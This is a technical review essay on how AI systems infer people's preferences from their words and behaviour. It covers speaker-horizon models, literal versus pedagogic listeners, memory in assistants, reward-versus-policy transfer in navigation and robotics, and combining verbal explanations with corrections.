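|---|---|
| Literal | 34.7 |
| Neural network | 35.0 |
| Pragmatic | 42.8 |
| Human (from the original pairs) | 44.3 |

Two crude rules about speakers closed most of the gap between the machine's literal score and the human score, even though the human learners had the help of seeing their score after every round. The rule about missing features suits a teacher, who leaves out what doesn't matter. It works badly for the hurried traveller, who didn't mention the price because the airline was enough to identify the flight. The rule would still treat price as less important to them.

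### How far ahead the speaker is thinking

Sumers and colleagues later put this difference into a single number, the speaker horizon H. It is how many decisions the speaker has in mind when choosing words, counting the present one. As in the Rational Speech Acts framework, speakers are more likely to say things with a higher utility, and the utility of an utterance u is

U(u) = (1/H) · U_present(u) + (1 − 1/H) · U_future(u)

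U_present is the reward the speaker expects if the listener acts on u with the options available now. U_future is that reward averaged over all sets of options that might come up later. At H = 1 only the present choice counts, and when H is large the speaker cares almost entirely about later choices. The fraction 1/H plays a similar role to α in Lin and colleagues' model.

In their test case, a guide advises a mushroom picker. There are nine mushrooms, one for each combination of three colours and three textures. Green is worth 2, blue −2, spotted 1, striped −1, and red and solid 0. Each patch contains three different mushrooms, so there are 84 possible patches. The guide can give one of nine instructions, such as "take the spotted red one", or one of 30 descriptions, which assign one of five values to one of the six features ("blue is −2"). The literal listener guesses when it can't carry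 out an instruction. When it hears a description, it treats the values of all other features as unknown and usually picks the mushroom that now looks best.

Suppose that a patch holds a spotted red mushroom, a solid blue one and a striped blue one, worth 1, −2 and −3. Putting these values into the formulas gives:

| What the guide says | Present | Future | Utility at H = 1 | Utility at H = 4 | Utility at H = 10 |
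|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| "Blue is −2" | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| "Green is +2" | −1.33 | 1.28 | −1.33 | 0.62 | 1.02 |

The instruction is best for this patch because the listener doesn't have to guess. Its future value is low because the spotted red mushroom appears in only a third of patches, and the listener has to guess in the others. "Blue is −2" helps in any patch that mixes blue mushrooms with others, which is 63 of the 84. When H is 9 or more, the best of the three is "green is +2", even though this patch has no green mushrooms and the listener would have to pick at random here.

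With only three mushrooms to choose from, a well-chosen description is almost as good as an instruction, even at H = 1. The advantage of instructions grows with the number of options, so a traveller facing a long list of flights has more reason to name a specific flight.

Sumers and colleagues then tested whether people behave like this. They recruited 119 participants online, kept the 99 who passed their checks, and had each one advise 28 tourists. Every tourist was about to visit one patch visible to the participant and zero, one or three hidden ones, so the horizon H was 1, 2 or 4. Participants picked an instruction or a description from menus and never learned what the tourist did with it. Across 2,772 utterances, they favoured instructions at H = 1 and descriptions at the longer horizons.

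Participants almost always told the truth, although the speaker model predicts that they will exaggerate. The model predicts exaggeration because a literal listener picks spotted mushrooms more reliably when told that spotted is worth 2 than when told its true value of 1.

### When the listener assumes too long a horizon

A pragmatic listener works backwards from its model of the speaker, so it needs a value for H. Suppose it hears "take the spotted red one" in the patch above. If it assumes H = 1, it learns little more than that spotted red beats the two blue mushrooms. If it assumes H = 10, it has to explain why a far-sighted guide would use their only message on a mushroom that is usually absent, and the obvious explanation is that spotted red mushrooms are among the best. The listener may then pass up green ones, which are better.

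An earlier version of the work, by Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, simulated this error. The speakers all had a horizon of 1, and the listeners assumed horizons from 1 to 10. Listeners who assumed a longer horizon than the speaker's over-generalised and earned less in later patches than the literal listener. Their solution was to have the listener infer the horizon along with the reward:

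p(θ | u, s) ∝ p(θ) · Σ p(H) · p_S(u | θ, s, H)

Here s is the current set of options, p_S is the speaker model, and the sum runs over the possible horizons 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10, which were equally likely.

Suppose the flight a traveller wants today is both the JetBlue flight and the earliest on the list, and they ask for "the earliest one". Before hearing this, the agent assigns a 20% probability to the traveller liking early flights in general and a 50% probability to their thinking beyond today. A traveller thinking only of today says "the earliest one" half the time and "the JetBlue one" the other half. A traveller thinking ahead says "the earliest one" 90% of the time if they like early flights and 10% if they don't.

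An agent that assumes the traveller is thinking ahead now puts the chance of a general liking for early flights at 69%. One that assumes the traveller is thinking only of today leaves it at 20%. An agent that infers both the preference and how far ahead the traveller is thinking arrives at 37%, and lowers the chance that the traveller was thinking ahead from 50% to 34%. Few travellers like early flights, so the phrase is easier to explain as a way of pointing to a particular early flight. If the traveller asks for the earliest flight on the next trip too, and is thinking as far ahead as before, the 37% rises to about 50%. The agent that assumes the traveller is thinking ahead would be at 95%.

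This caution makes the agent learn more slowly when the traveller did mean it. In the mushroom experiment, the effect was small. Sumers and colleagues ran several listeners on the participants' utterances and measured the average reward each would earn per later patch, where a perfect picker earns 1.75.

| Listener | Average reward in later patches |
|---|---|
| Literal | 0.79 |
| Assumes H = 1 | 0.83 |
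| Assumes H = 4 | 0.91 |
| Knows the true H | 0.93 |
| Infers H | 0.94 |

The listener that inferred the horizon H did slightly better than the one that knew it, because participants who had been told about a single patch didn't always talk as if only that patch mattered. When the listeners then also learned from their own picks, the one that knew H did slightly better. Over 25 picks, it lost 9.42 points of reward compared with perfect picking, and the one that inferred H lost 9.55.

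The simulated failure doesn't appear in these averages. The listener that assumed H = 4 overestimated the horizon for two-thirds of the tourists, yet it comfortably beat the literal listener, and underestimating the horizon hurt performance more than overestimating it. However, the participants were all trying to be helpful, and assuming a horizon of 4 is a milder mistake than assuming 10. The evidence that overestimating the horizon can be worse than not reasoning about the speaker at all comes from simulation.

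The listener that inferred H did misread speakers when they gave descriptions. Compared with the literal listener, it gained 0.42 per patch on the 1,203 instructions but lost 0.07 on the 1,569 descriptions. It allowed for exaggeration even though the participants had meant what they said, so when it heard that spotted was worth 1, it kept some belief that the value was 2.

### The case for taking people literally

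Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, argue that when a robot is unsure whether a person is teaching it, it should assume they aren't. They studied demonstrations, not words. Their literal human does whatever scores best, while their pedagogic human picks actions that will inform a watching robot. They also define a literal robot and a pedagogic robot, each of which assumes the matching kind of human.

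Suppose a robot is trying to learn whether it may walk on the grass, starting from even odds, and sees a person take the pavement. A literal human who knows the grass is allowed would take each route half the time, so the literal robot concludes that the grass is allowed with probability 1/3. A pedagogic human would have walked on the grass to show that it was allowed, so the pedagogic robot concludes that it is forbidden. If the person was just walking home, the pedagogic robot is far too confident in that conclusion.

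Write U(human, robot) for the payoff that the pair share. Milli and Dragan prove that in any game with a shared payoff

U(pedagogic, pedagogic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pedagogic)

The first inequality holds because the pedagogic robot is by definition the best partner for a pedagogic human. The second holds because teaching is meant to help the robot, so a pedagogic human does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal human would. The third holds because the literal robot is the best partner for a literal human. The literal robot therefore has the better worst case, but the proof doesn't show that it is better on average. If most people teach, the pedagogic robot might gain a lot with them and lose only a little with the rest.

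They then used data from 60 people who had crossed a grid with three colours of tile, each either safe or costing two points. Half of the people scored only for their own route, and the other half also earned what a learner scored after watching them. The pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. With people who were teaching, the pedagogic robot did no better than the literal robot, and if anything slightly worse, which the theory doesn't predict.

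Part of the explanation is that people are inconsistent teachers. The pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70% of people in the teaching condition. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population like that, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%. That would still have beaten the literal robot, so people must also depart from the model in ways that nobody has identified. A mixture of the two human models predicted people's routes much better, but giving it to the robot didn't help.

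Milli and Dragan show that a model that predicts behaviour better can be worse for inferring the objective behind it. In their constructed example, the better predictor assigns the data four times the probability that the other model does, but assigns a lower probability to the true objectives. This happens because both models also wrongly assume that two objectives are equally common, when one accounts for six of the nine observations, and the other model's error about behaviour happens to compensate. Real systems also make several mistakes at once, so better prediction may not improve their inferences either, but the example is no reason to prefer a bad model of people.

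"Literal" also means different things in the two lines of work. Milli and Dragan's literal robot still infers a reward function from what the person did. The most similar listener in the mushroom study is the one that assumes H = 1, not the one that obeys and otherwise guesses. The H = 1 listener scored 0.83, against 0.91 for the one that assumed H = 4, so the mushroom data don't support the advice to assume that nobody is teaching. Participants in that study had only 25 possible messages, which may have left them less room to depart from the model's predictions than a free walk across a grid would.

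A listener that simply obeys instructions can also go wrong. In the mushroom experiment, 57% of instructions named a mushroom other than the best one overall, since the best one was often not in the patch. A listener that kept following such an instruction took the named mushroom even after its own experience suggested another was better.

Milli and Dragan's last argument is that people may find a simple machine easier to teach. For example, a traveller who knows that the agent treats every request as a one-off will learn to say "always book JetBlue" when they mean it.

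### One-off requests in assistants with memory

A traveller asks for a refundable fare because a meeting may move. If the assistant stores "prefers refundable fares", it will pay extra on every later trip. The assistant can make this mistake when it writes a memory or when it uses one.

At the writing stage, designers have mostly replaced the horizon with a yes-or-no question. *Rhea* (2025) uses a language model to classify whether a message is a "global instruction", meaning one that affects all later replies. *MemBubble* (2026) extracts preferences from conversations using rules that exclude anything that is only a one-off task or request for help. Neither allows for the 37% in the flight example, where a single request should produce only a weak belief that a second could strengthen.

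It is hard to say how often a single request reflects a lasting taste. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) followed 1,554 cases of a user engaging with a category of content. The user kept coming back in 77% of them, the interest faded in 13%, and only 1% were short bursts. But the sample included only cases of sustained engagement, which excluded most passing interests.

Language models also often fail to recognise when a remembered preference is irrelevant. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) gave models a request along with a stored preference and asked whether the preference should be ignored, support the answer or dominate it. In one example, a user who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for something to fall asleep to. When the preference should have been ignored, people and models chose correctly at very different rates: people 86% of the time,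 DeepSeek-V3 38%, GPT-4.1 28%, GPT-5 12% and the small Qwen2.5-7B 6%. The prompts had told the models to judge whether the preference applied. Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models do worse, which fits the three larger models but not the smallest, which scored lowest.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on whether memories from one part of a user's life distort answers about another, and found a median failure rate of 53%. The researchers searched for combinations of memory and question that made models fail, so we can infer little from that figure about ordinary conversations. *OP-Bench* (2026) used synthetic conversations to test for over-personalisation, and found that adding a memory system cut scores by 26.2% to 61.1%. All three tests concern real preferences applied in the wrong place. None measures how often an assistant mistakes a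 passing request for a preference, though that mistake would harm the traveller in much the same way.

Feng and colleagues trace these failures to a tendency to reuse whatever words the model's input contains, including the stored memory. The failures don't come from too much reasoning about the speaker. Their remedy is pragmatic inference. For each possible use of the preference, the model imagines what the user would have said if they had intended it, and compares that with what they did say. Someone who wanted strongly rhythmic music to sleep to would probably have mentioned it. On requests with several stored preferences, this raised the share of cases in which the model handled every preference correctly from 7%, with the best prompting method, to 24%. On failures collected from a commercial assistant, the share rose from 48% to 73%.

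Recording where a preference applies also helps. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, sorted the memories in the model's input by area of life instead of listing them together, and reduced leakage between areas by 8.8% on average across seven models. Developers face the same problem when they train feedback into the model itself. *RLVF* (2024) found that models given verbal feedback also applied it to prompts where it was irrelevant. A training method designed to hold behaviour steady on those prompts greatly reduced this, with a small loss where the feedback did apply.

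An assistant can also be too forgetful. *SEQUOR* (2026) tested models on 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each and found that they followed users' constraints less accurately as the conversations went on. Treating every request as a one-off would make that worse, and the traveller would have to repeat themselves. They would notice that, but if the agent wrongly infers a preference for refundable fares, the traveller can lose money for months because they may never see the cheaper fares the agent passed over. For the agent that is 37% sure its user likes early flights, asking "do you usually want the earliest one?" does less harm than either mistake.

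## Do rewards learned from language transfer to new environments better than policies do?

The listeners in the flight and mushroom experiments all store a reward function but differ in how they infer it from a person's words. A separate question is whether to store a reward function at all, or to train a policy that maps words directly to actions. People often mistake this question for the main one because both concern new environments and systems that learn from behaviour.

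Fu and colleagues ran the best-known comparison, using a simulated household robot. In houses it had never seen, planning with the learned reward function succeeded on 36.4% of tasks, compared with 8.5% for a policy trained to copy the best actions. But the planner had a complete map of each new house, and the advantage disappeared when the agent had to find its way by trial and error.

### Why a policy has more to learn

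Fu and colleagues' fruit-bowl detector works as a reward in any house, whereas a policy needs a different route for each one. Their policy also had no memory of the rooms it had passed through, so in a new house its actions could depend only on the command, the current view and patterns learned from the training houses.

They made the reward depend on what the agent sees instead of where it stands on the grid, because the same grid square may be a kitchen in one house and a bathroom in another.

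Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, distinguish what to do, which the reward captures, from how to do it, which the policy captures. They expected knowledge of what to do to transfer more easily, because the meaning of a command changes less than the behaviour needed to carry it out.

### The house experiment

Fu and colleagues built 1,413 tasks in 76 simulated houses. About half were navigation ("go to X"), and the rest were pick-and-place ("move X to Y"). The robot could step forward, turn left, turn right or interact with an object, and it had 30 steps to finish each task. It saw four small images, one in each direction, with every pixel labelled by object type. The labels removed most of the difficulty of recognising objects.

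The training set had 1,004 tasks. One test set had 236 new tasks in the training houses, with unfamiliar combinations of objects and places, and the other had 173 tasks in new houses.

Fu and colleagues trained the reward network with maximum-entropy IRL. Their exact planner during training was Q-iteration, which needs the full layout of the house because it computes the long-run value of every action in every state. For the main test, they ran the same planner on the learned reward in the test houses.

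They compared this with four other methods:

- **Cloned policy.** A network of almost the same design learned to copy the optimal action probabilities.
- **AGILE.** This is Bahdanau and colleagues' method, which trains a discriminator to recognise states that satisfy a command and uses its output as the reward.
- **GAIL-Exact.** Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a discriminator to tell the expert's behaviour from the agent's. This version used the exact planner during training.
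- **Regression on the true reward.** The network learned directly from the correct reward values, which would not be available in practice, so this gives a rough ceiling.

| Method | Training tasks (%) | New tasks, same houses (%) | New houses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy | 40.3 | 19.6 | 8.5 |
| AGILE | 18.0 | 16.8 | 15.1 |
| GAIL-Exact | 66.9 | 49.8 | 28.3 |
| Learned reward (IRL) | 66.9 | 51.9 | 36.4 |
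| Regression on the true reward | 86.1 | 74.1 | 65.7 |

On the 173 tasks in new houses, these rates correspond to about 15 successes for the cloned policy, 63 for the learned reward and 114 for regression. The cloned policy completed none of the pick-and-place tasks there.

The cloned policy also failed on most of its training tasks, so poor transfer only partly explains its failures in new houses. Still, it kept only about a fifth of its training success there, while the learned reward kept more than half. Fu and colleagues suspect that commands naming only the goal are especially hard for a policy, which has to connect the words to the layout of each house.

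GAIL-Exact matched IRL on the training tasks but did worse in new houses. Fu and colleagues' explanation is that a discriminator can produce the right behaviour in training without representing the true reward. IRL's lead over GAIL-Exact in new houses is about 14 tasks, so it is weaker evidence than IRL's lead over cloning.

The learned reward also had errors, and a common one was rewarding the robot for reaching the destination without putting the object down. Some commands were ambiguous too, since a house may contain two beds.

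### The planning bottleneck

The exact planner gave the reward-based agent a large advantage because it could evaluate the reward at every position in the new house before the robot moved. The cloned policy had only the current view, so the comparison of 36.4% with 8.5% is between a reward function plus a map and a policy with no map.

Fu and colleagues also tested the learned reward without the map, using deep Q-learning (DQN), which estimates the values of actions by trial and error in the new house. They ran DQN with and without potential shaping, a bonus for moving to better states. Their bonus came from the optimal value function, so it signalled at every step whether the robot was getting closer to success, but computing it requires the map.

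| Reward, tested in new houses | Exact planner (%) | DQN with shaping (%) | DQN without shaping (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned by IRL | 36.4 | 14.9 | 8.0 |
| Regression on the true reward | 65.7 | 57.5 | 9.2 |

Without shaping, the learned reward did no better than the cloned policy's 8.5%. Regression on the true reward did barely better, so most of this failure comes from exploration. A robot that moves at random almost never finds the fruit bowl within 30 steps, and until it does, it has nothing to learn from, even with a perfect reward.

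With shaping, the two rewards give different results. Fu and colleagues attribute this to small spurious values that IRL leaves around the house. Suppose reaching the bowl gives a reward of 10 and takes 20 steps, while a corner of the hallway wrongly gives 0.1 per step. With their discount factor of 0.99, the bowl is worth about 8.2 at the start, and 30 steps in the corner are worth about 2.6. A planner goes to the bowl, but a learner that hasn't yet found the bowl has only experienced the corner's reward and settles there. Training does little to remove such errors because IRL evaluates a reward by the best behaviour under it.

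With DQN, the learned reward did about as badly in the training houses (12.9% with shaping) as in new ones (14.9%), so the difficulty was using the reward without a map, not moving it to a new house.

### Learned goal discriminators

AGILE learns from examples of goal states paired with instructions and needs no demonstrations of how to reach them. Its discriminator treats these examples as positive and the states the agent reaches during training as negative. The agent receives a reward of 1 whenever the discriminator gives its state a probability above 0.5 of satisfying the instruction.

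As the agent improves, many of its states used as negative examples are actually successes. Bahdanau and colleagues therefore ranked the agent's states by the discriminator's score and discarded the top 75%. Without this step, the discriminator learned to penalise correct behaviour.

The experiments used a small grid world where the agent arranges coloured blocks. There were 990 instructions, such as putting a red circle directly above a blue square, all written in a formal language. The agent reached 99.5% success, close to the 99.9% reached by an agent trained on the true reward with an extra learning aid. When a tenth of the instructions were held out of training, the agent did as well on those as on the ones it had trained on.

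To test a changed environment, they made red squares immovable after training. Success on instructions that mentioned red squares fell from 98% to 52%, even though almost all of those tasks were still possible. They then froze the discriminator and let the policy practise in the changed environment with the discriminator's rewards, and success rose to 69.3%. This fits the idea that a learned reward stays valid after a change that breaks the policy, but the practice recovered only a little over a third of the loss. The test was also mild, since the blocks, the grid and the language stayed the same.

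In Fu and colleagues' house environments, AGILE scored 15.1%, better than the cloned policy but well below IRL. AGILE used DQN as the optimiser while learning its discriminator, and with DQN it solved only navigation tasks. Difficulty with planning can therefore make the learned reward worse, as well as making it harder to use afterwards.

### Instructions written by people

The commands in both experiments came from templates. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals* (Zhou and Small, 2021) instead used instructions that people had written for routes through photographed buildings, averaging 29 words. The dataset, Room-2-Room, has 61 buildings for training and 11 unseen ones for validation. An agent succeeds if it stops within three metres of the goal.

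Their method trains a policy and a reward function together, with the policy learning from sampled experience instead of an exact planner. It adds a goal generator, a network that writes an instruction for any route. If the agent enters the wrong bedroom, the generator writes an instruction describing the route the agent took, and the instruction and route become a new positive example for the reward function. The generator also writes extra instructions for the policy to practise.

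| Method | Familiar buildings (%) | Unseen buildings (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy | 44.5 | 30.0 |
| Fu and colleagues' method, with sampled experience | 35.9 | 21.6 |
| AGILE | 23.1 | 25.3 |
| Zhou and Small, without the goal generator | 44.9 | 30.8 |
| Zhou and Small, full method | 53.0 | 35.7 |
| Full method, plus practice in the unseen buildings | – | 49.1 |

Without its exact planner, the method from the house experiment did worse than cloning. Zhou and Small attribute the gap between that method and their own basic version to its lack of an attention mechanism, which lets a network focus on the relevant words of a long instruction. Even with attention, IRL beat cloning by less than a point in unseen buildings, so the gains came from the generator.

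The method in the last row used no human instructions or demonstrations from the new buildings. A policy that does not use instructions explored them and produced 15,000 routes, the generator described each one, and the system trained on the routes and descriptions. This closed much of the gap to the 64.5% achieved by an earlier system that could search the buildings exhaustively.

These figures mostly measure how well a policy transfers. In every row but the last, the policy ran in the unseen buildings without further training, and the reward function was used only during training. In the last row, practice updated the reward and the policy together, so the experiment never tests a fixed reward in a new building.

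The instructions also make the task easier for a policy. A typical one directs the agent along a hallway, through a particular door and to a piece of furniture, which gives the policy much of the plan. Fu and colleagues deliberately excluded such directions from their instructions. This probably helps explain why cloning reached 30.0% in unseen buildings here and 8.5% in new houses in their dataset, though the two datasets differ in many other ways.

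### Recent comparisons with robots

Two recent studies are relevant to this comparison, though neither repeats the test in new houses. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, trained a reward model to estimate how far through a task a robot is, given a video and an instruction. Because successful demonstrations contain no failures, they also played parts of the videos backwards. A robot that reaches for a cup and then appears to retreat looks as if it has dropped the cup, and the model learns to lower its estimate.

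They pre-trained a policy on 20 simulated tasks with five demonstrations each, then tested it on eight new tasks. The policy alone had a success rate near zero, but after 100,000 steps of practice with the learned reward, it reached 79%. A policy that practised for just as long with only a bonus for success stayed near zero, so practice alone doesn't explain the gain. The house experiment lacked this control, since only the reward-based agent had access to the new environment.

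On a real two-armed robot, an hour of practice raised average success over five tasks from 12% to 68%. Two of the five resembled the training tasks. A person also had to reset the scene and signal success. Zhang and colleagues found that the reward didn't help a policy that confidently did the wrong task. The starting policy provides the exploration that Fu and colleagues' DQN agent lacked, so how much a good reward helps still depends on having a policy that transfers to some extent.

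Kwok, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning*, compared two uses of the same data, fine-tuning a robot policy on reworded instructions and training a verifier to score how well a proposed action fits the instruction and the current view. At each decision, the policy proposed 40 actions, five for each of eight wordings of the instruction, and the verifier chose one.

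In simulation, adding the verifier to the original policy beat fine-tuning by 15 percentage points on familiar tasks and 12 in scenes with unfamiliar clutter. Combining the verifier with fine-tuning gave 65.5% and 62.0%, respectively. The abstract's larger gains of 22 and 13 points appear to describe this combination. The verifier is only partly like a reward function because it scores the next few movements, not outcomes. It could score reaching for the can higher than reaching for the cup, but it couldn't plan a route to another room.

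Rewards can add less when the starting policy is already strong. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) turned a vision-language model into a reward model and used it to refine a policy on simulated tasks that the reward model hadn't trained on. Success rose from 55.6% to 58.9%. With the simulator's true reward and the same amount of practice, the policy reached only 60.7%, so a perfect reward model would have added less than two points. These differences are also small compared with the variation between evaluation runs, and Wu and colleagues trained only one policy for each condition. As in the house experiment, a better reward helped little without a better way to optimise it.

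### Why this doesn't settle whether to keep the words

The 36.4% supports storing a reward function, but the action-only model in FlightPref does that just as the joint model does.

A joint model could also infer little more from the commands, because a command like "go to the cup" gives the whole goal and the speakers' wording revealed no wider preference.

Human-written instructions don't change this, because of how the systems use them. Three people described each Room-2-Room route, and their descriptions differed. Zhou and Small's generator treats such variation as differences in wording, so that the agent learns to follow instructions however they are worded. A joint model would treat it as possible evidence of what each writer cares about.

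None of these experiments includes a joint model. A direct test would give a household robot commands from someone with lasting preferences, such as keeping off the carpet, and then move the robot to a new house. An action-only model and a joint model could each infer those preferences and use the same planner, so any difference in success would come from the joint model's use of the words as evidence. If the action-only model wrongly inferred that the person likes long routes, its learned reward would carry that mistake into every new house.

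## Does combining words with behaviour still help now that language models read the instructions?

The listener in FlightPref picked the wrong flight in about a quarter of rounds, and its model of the speaker included only a short list of alternative sentences. Current language models understand instructions far better. One of them might now be able to infer a person's reward function from their words alone, so that watching their behaviour would add nothing.

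For ordinary users, the evidence suggests that combining words with behaviour still helps. In a driving experiment with 15 non-experts, a system that combined their steering corrections with their spoken explanations learned the intended preferences more accurately than one that used only the corrections. It also did better than a version that left the whole update to a language model. In simulation, where the explanations were clearly worded, the language model did just as well without the formula for combining explanations and corrections.

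These newer systems also avoid one weakness of the two-stage pipeline, which has to guess the behaviour from a sentence. The person usually demonstrates the task or corrects the robot by hand, so the system observes the behaviour. If the words still help, they do so even though the system already has the right action.

### Marking which details matter

Hwang and colleagues built Masked IRL for a robot arm that carries a mug of coffee past a table, a laptop and a person. The state is a list of 19 numbers: three for the gripper's position, nine for its rotation, and seven for the positions of the person, the laptop and the table. Simulated people care about up to five features, which are the mug's orientation and its distance from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face. Each feature has a weight of 1, −1 or 0. Excluding the case where every weight is 0, there are 3⁵ − 1 = 242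 possible preferences.

The reward network receives the instruction and the 19 raw numbers, not the five features. To keep its scores from depending on irrelevant numbers, Hwang and colleagues ask GPT-4o, for each demonstration and its instruction, which of the 19 matter. For "Stay away from the laptop", an accurate answer keeps only the positions of the gripper and the laptop. Training then minimises the usual maximum-entropy IRL loss plus λ times a masking loss:

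L_mask = average over demonstrations of Σₛ Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) · |r(s⁽ʲ⁾ | ℓ) − r(s | ℓ)|

Here ℓ is the instruction, s is a state on the demonstrated path, and mⱼ is 1 if GPT-4o marked element j as relevant and 0 if it didn't. The state s⁽ʲ⁾ is s with a random number between 0 and 1 added to element j. The loss is large when changing an irrelevant element changes the reward.

In a linear reward, if element j has weight w, the noise changes the score by w times a number that averages one half, so each state adds |w|/2 to the penalty. Suppose a traveller says "the JetBlue one" and books an expensive JetBlue flight, and the language model marks the airline as relevant and the price as irrelevant. A weight on JetBlue and a weight on high prices explain the booking equally well, but only the price weight is penalised. Training therefore shifts the weight to JetBlue, whereas IRL on the booking alone splits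 it evenly between the two.

A simpler method is to set the irrelevant numbers to zero, so that the network never receives them. Hwang and colleagues found that this hard masking worked with perfect masks but did poorly with GPT-4o's, especially as the number of demonstrations grew. They explain that a wrong mask deletes information the network needs. If the language model mistakenly marks the airline as irrelevant, the network can't learn a preference for JetBlue from any number of bookings. The masking loss only penalizes the weight on JetBlue, so the weight can still grow if the bookings support it strongly enough.

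The main experiment trained each model on 40 preferences and then adapted it to 30 new ones, using up to ten demonstrations per preference. Models were scored by win rate, which is how often the learned reward agreed with the true one about which of two trajectories was better. The trajectories and object layouts were new. Masked IRL generalised well from as few as five demonstrations per preference. To match it, hard masking needed up to 33% more demonstrations, and a model that used the instruction only as an input, like Fu and colleagues' reward network, needed up to 4.7 times as many. Every model trained on demonstrations of the 30 new preferences before the test, so the result shows how quickly a model adapts to a new preference, not how well it would follow an instruction about that preference with no demonstrations.

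In a test on a real robot, two experts guided the arm by hand to produce 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences. Hwang and colleagues then evaluated the models on test preferences without further training. They measured regret, the gap in true reward between the trajectory the model picked and the best one available. Regret was 44.8% lower with GPT-4o's masks than with the instruction as an input only, and 59.4% lower with perfect masks, so mistakes in GPT-4o's masks removed some of the benefit, but less than half.

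### Clarifying vague commands

People often leave out the part of a command that seems obvious to them. Hwang and colleagues tested commands with no object ("Stay close") and commands with no relation ("Table"). They gave GPT-5 the command, the demonstrated path and the shortest path between the same two points, and asked for a clearer command that would explain the difference between the paths. If the demonstrated path stays farther from the table than the shortest path does, "Stay away" becomes "Stay away from the table". When several readings fit, GPT-5 returns all of them, though it returned only 1.12 readings on average.

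GPT-5's answers included the right command 76.4% of the time. Clarifying the commands also made GPT-4o's masks more precise. The share of marked elements that were relevant rose from 53% to 71%, compared with 79% for commands that were clear from the start. The share of relevant elements that GPT-4o marked fell slightly, from 91% to 88%.

On test preferences, Masked IRL with clarified commands had a 21.4% higher win rate than a model that received the vague commands only as an input. Both the masks and the clarification contributed to this gain, and clarification also improved the other methods. The test covered only six preferences, each about a single object. Hwang and colleagues trained on the most accurate of five rounds of clarification, so the models received better commands than GPT-5 typically produced.

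Clarification is a form of joint inference that uses whole sentences instead of probabilities. When GPT-5 names the wrong object, training proceeds as if the person had given the wrong command, just as a booking pipeline uses its listener's top answer as if it were correct.

### Combining a correction with an explanation

*QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) keeps the probabilities. The robot plans a path with its current weights θ, and the person can push it off that path while explaining why. For example, a driver approaching roadworks might turn the wheel and say "Stay far from the cones!" The turn also moves the car out of the centre of its lane, so a system that learns only from the turn will infer that the driver dislikes driving in the centre of the lane.

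For each feature, let d be the change in its weight, and let ΔΦ be the feature's total over the corrected path minus its total over the planned one. Two calls to GPT-4o interpret the explanation. The first gives r, which is 1 if the explanation concerns this feature and 0 if it doesn't. The second gives a suggested change μ and a confidence m between 0 and 1. The log-probability of d is then

d·ΔΦ − Λd²/2 − (μ − d)²/(2σ²) + constant

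The term d·ΔΦ comes from the noisily rational choice model and favours weights under which the corrected path beats the planned one. The term with Λ is a prior belief that the weight hasn't changed. Λ is small when r is 1 and very large when r is 0, so the weights of features the driver wasn't talking about barely change. The last term treats μ as a noisy measurement of the change the driver wants. Its variance σ² falls towards zero as the confidence m approaches 1.

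The most probable d is where the slope is zero:

ΔΦ − Λd + (μ − d)/σ² = 0

Multiplying by σ² and collecting the terms in d gives

d = (σ²·ΔΦ + μ) / (Λσ² + 1)

If the language model's estimate is certain, σ² is zero and d equals μ, so only the words determine d. If the estimate is very uncertain, σ² is very large and d is close to ΔΦ/Λ, the update from the correction alone.

Suppose the turn of the wheel raises the cone-distance feature by 0.4 and lowers lane alignment by 0.3. With Λ = 1, learning from the correction alone changes the cone and lane weights by the same amounts. Now suppose the driver also says the cone is the problem, and GPT-4o suggests raising the cone weight by 2. With the paper's formula for σ² and its scale set to 1, the cone weight rises by 0.50 at a confidence of 0.2, by 1.20 at 0.5 and by 1.91 at 0.8. The lane weight hardly changes at any of these levels if GPT-4o marks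 lane position as irrelevant and suggests no change to its weight.

The implementation also caps μ at five times the size of ΔΦ. This keeps the learning stable, but it prevents words from changing the weight of a feature that the correction left alone. Unlike Lin and colleagues' joint model, this system would learn nothing from a remark about long stopovers if all the flights on offer had similar stopovers.

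The formula may also count the correction twice. The prompt for μ includes the feature changes and the weights after an update from the correction, so GPT-4o's suggestion already reflects the driver's movement, and the formula then adds ΔΦ again. This hardly matters when the confidence is high, because ΔΦ then has little weight, but it matters more for vague explanations.

### What the explanations added

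Abi Nader and colleagues tested the method in a driving simulator with a simulated person who cared most about avoiding cones and other cars. The error is the average squared difference between the learned and true weights, after rescaling both so that only their relative sizes count. In the third column below, the explanation serves only to choose which weights the correction may change.

| Road scene | Correction only | Correction, limited to relevant features | QuickLAP | Reduction against correction only |
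|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cone | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 70% |
| Cone and puddle | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 87% |
| Cone, puddle and car, three lanes | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 23% |
| Several of each, four lanes | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 35% |

The abstract claims a reduction of over 70%, but the reduction reaches 70% only in the two simplest scenes, and the average error over all four scenes fell by 59%. The 0.08 is also uncertain, because its standard error across the six phrasings is 0.11.

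Knowing which feature the driver meant accounts for about half of the gain in the simpler scenes and less than a third in the busier ones. The rest comes from μ, which sets how far the weight moves. Some of μ's contribution may be due to step size, because the true weight on cones was far larger than the weight on lane position, and a correction alone moves the cone weight only a little at a time. A bigger step would help the correction-only learner reach the cone weight faster, but it would also increase its error about the lane.

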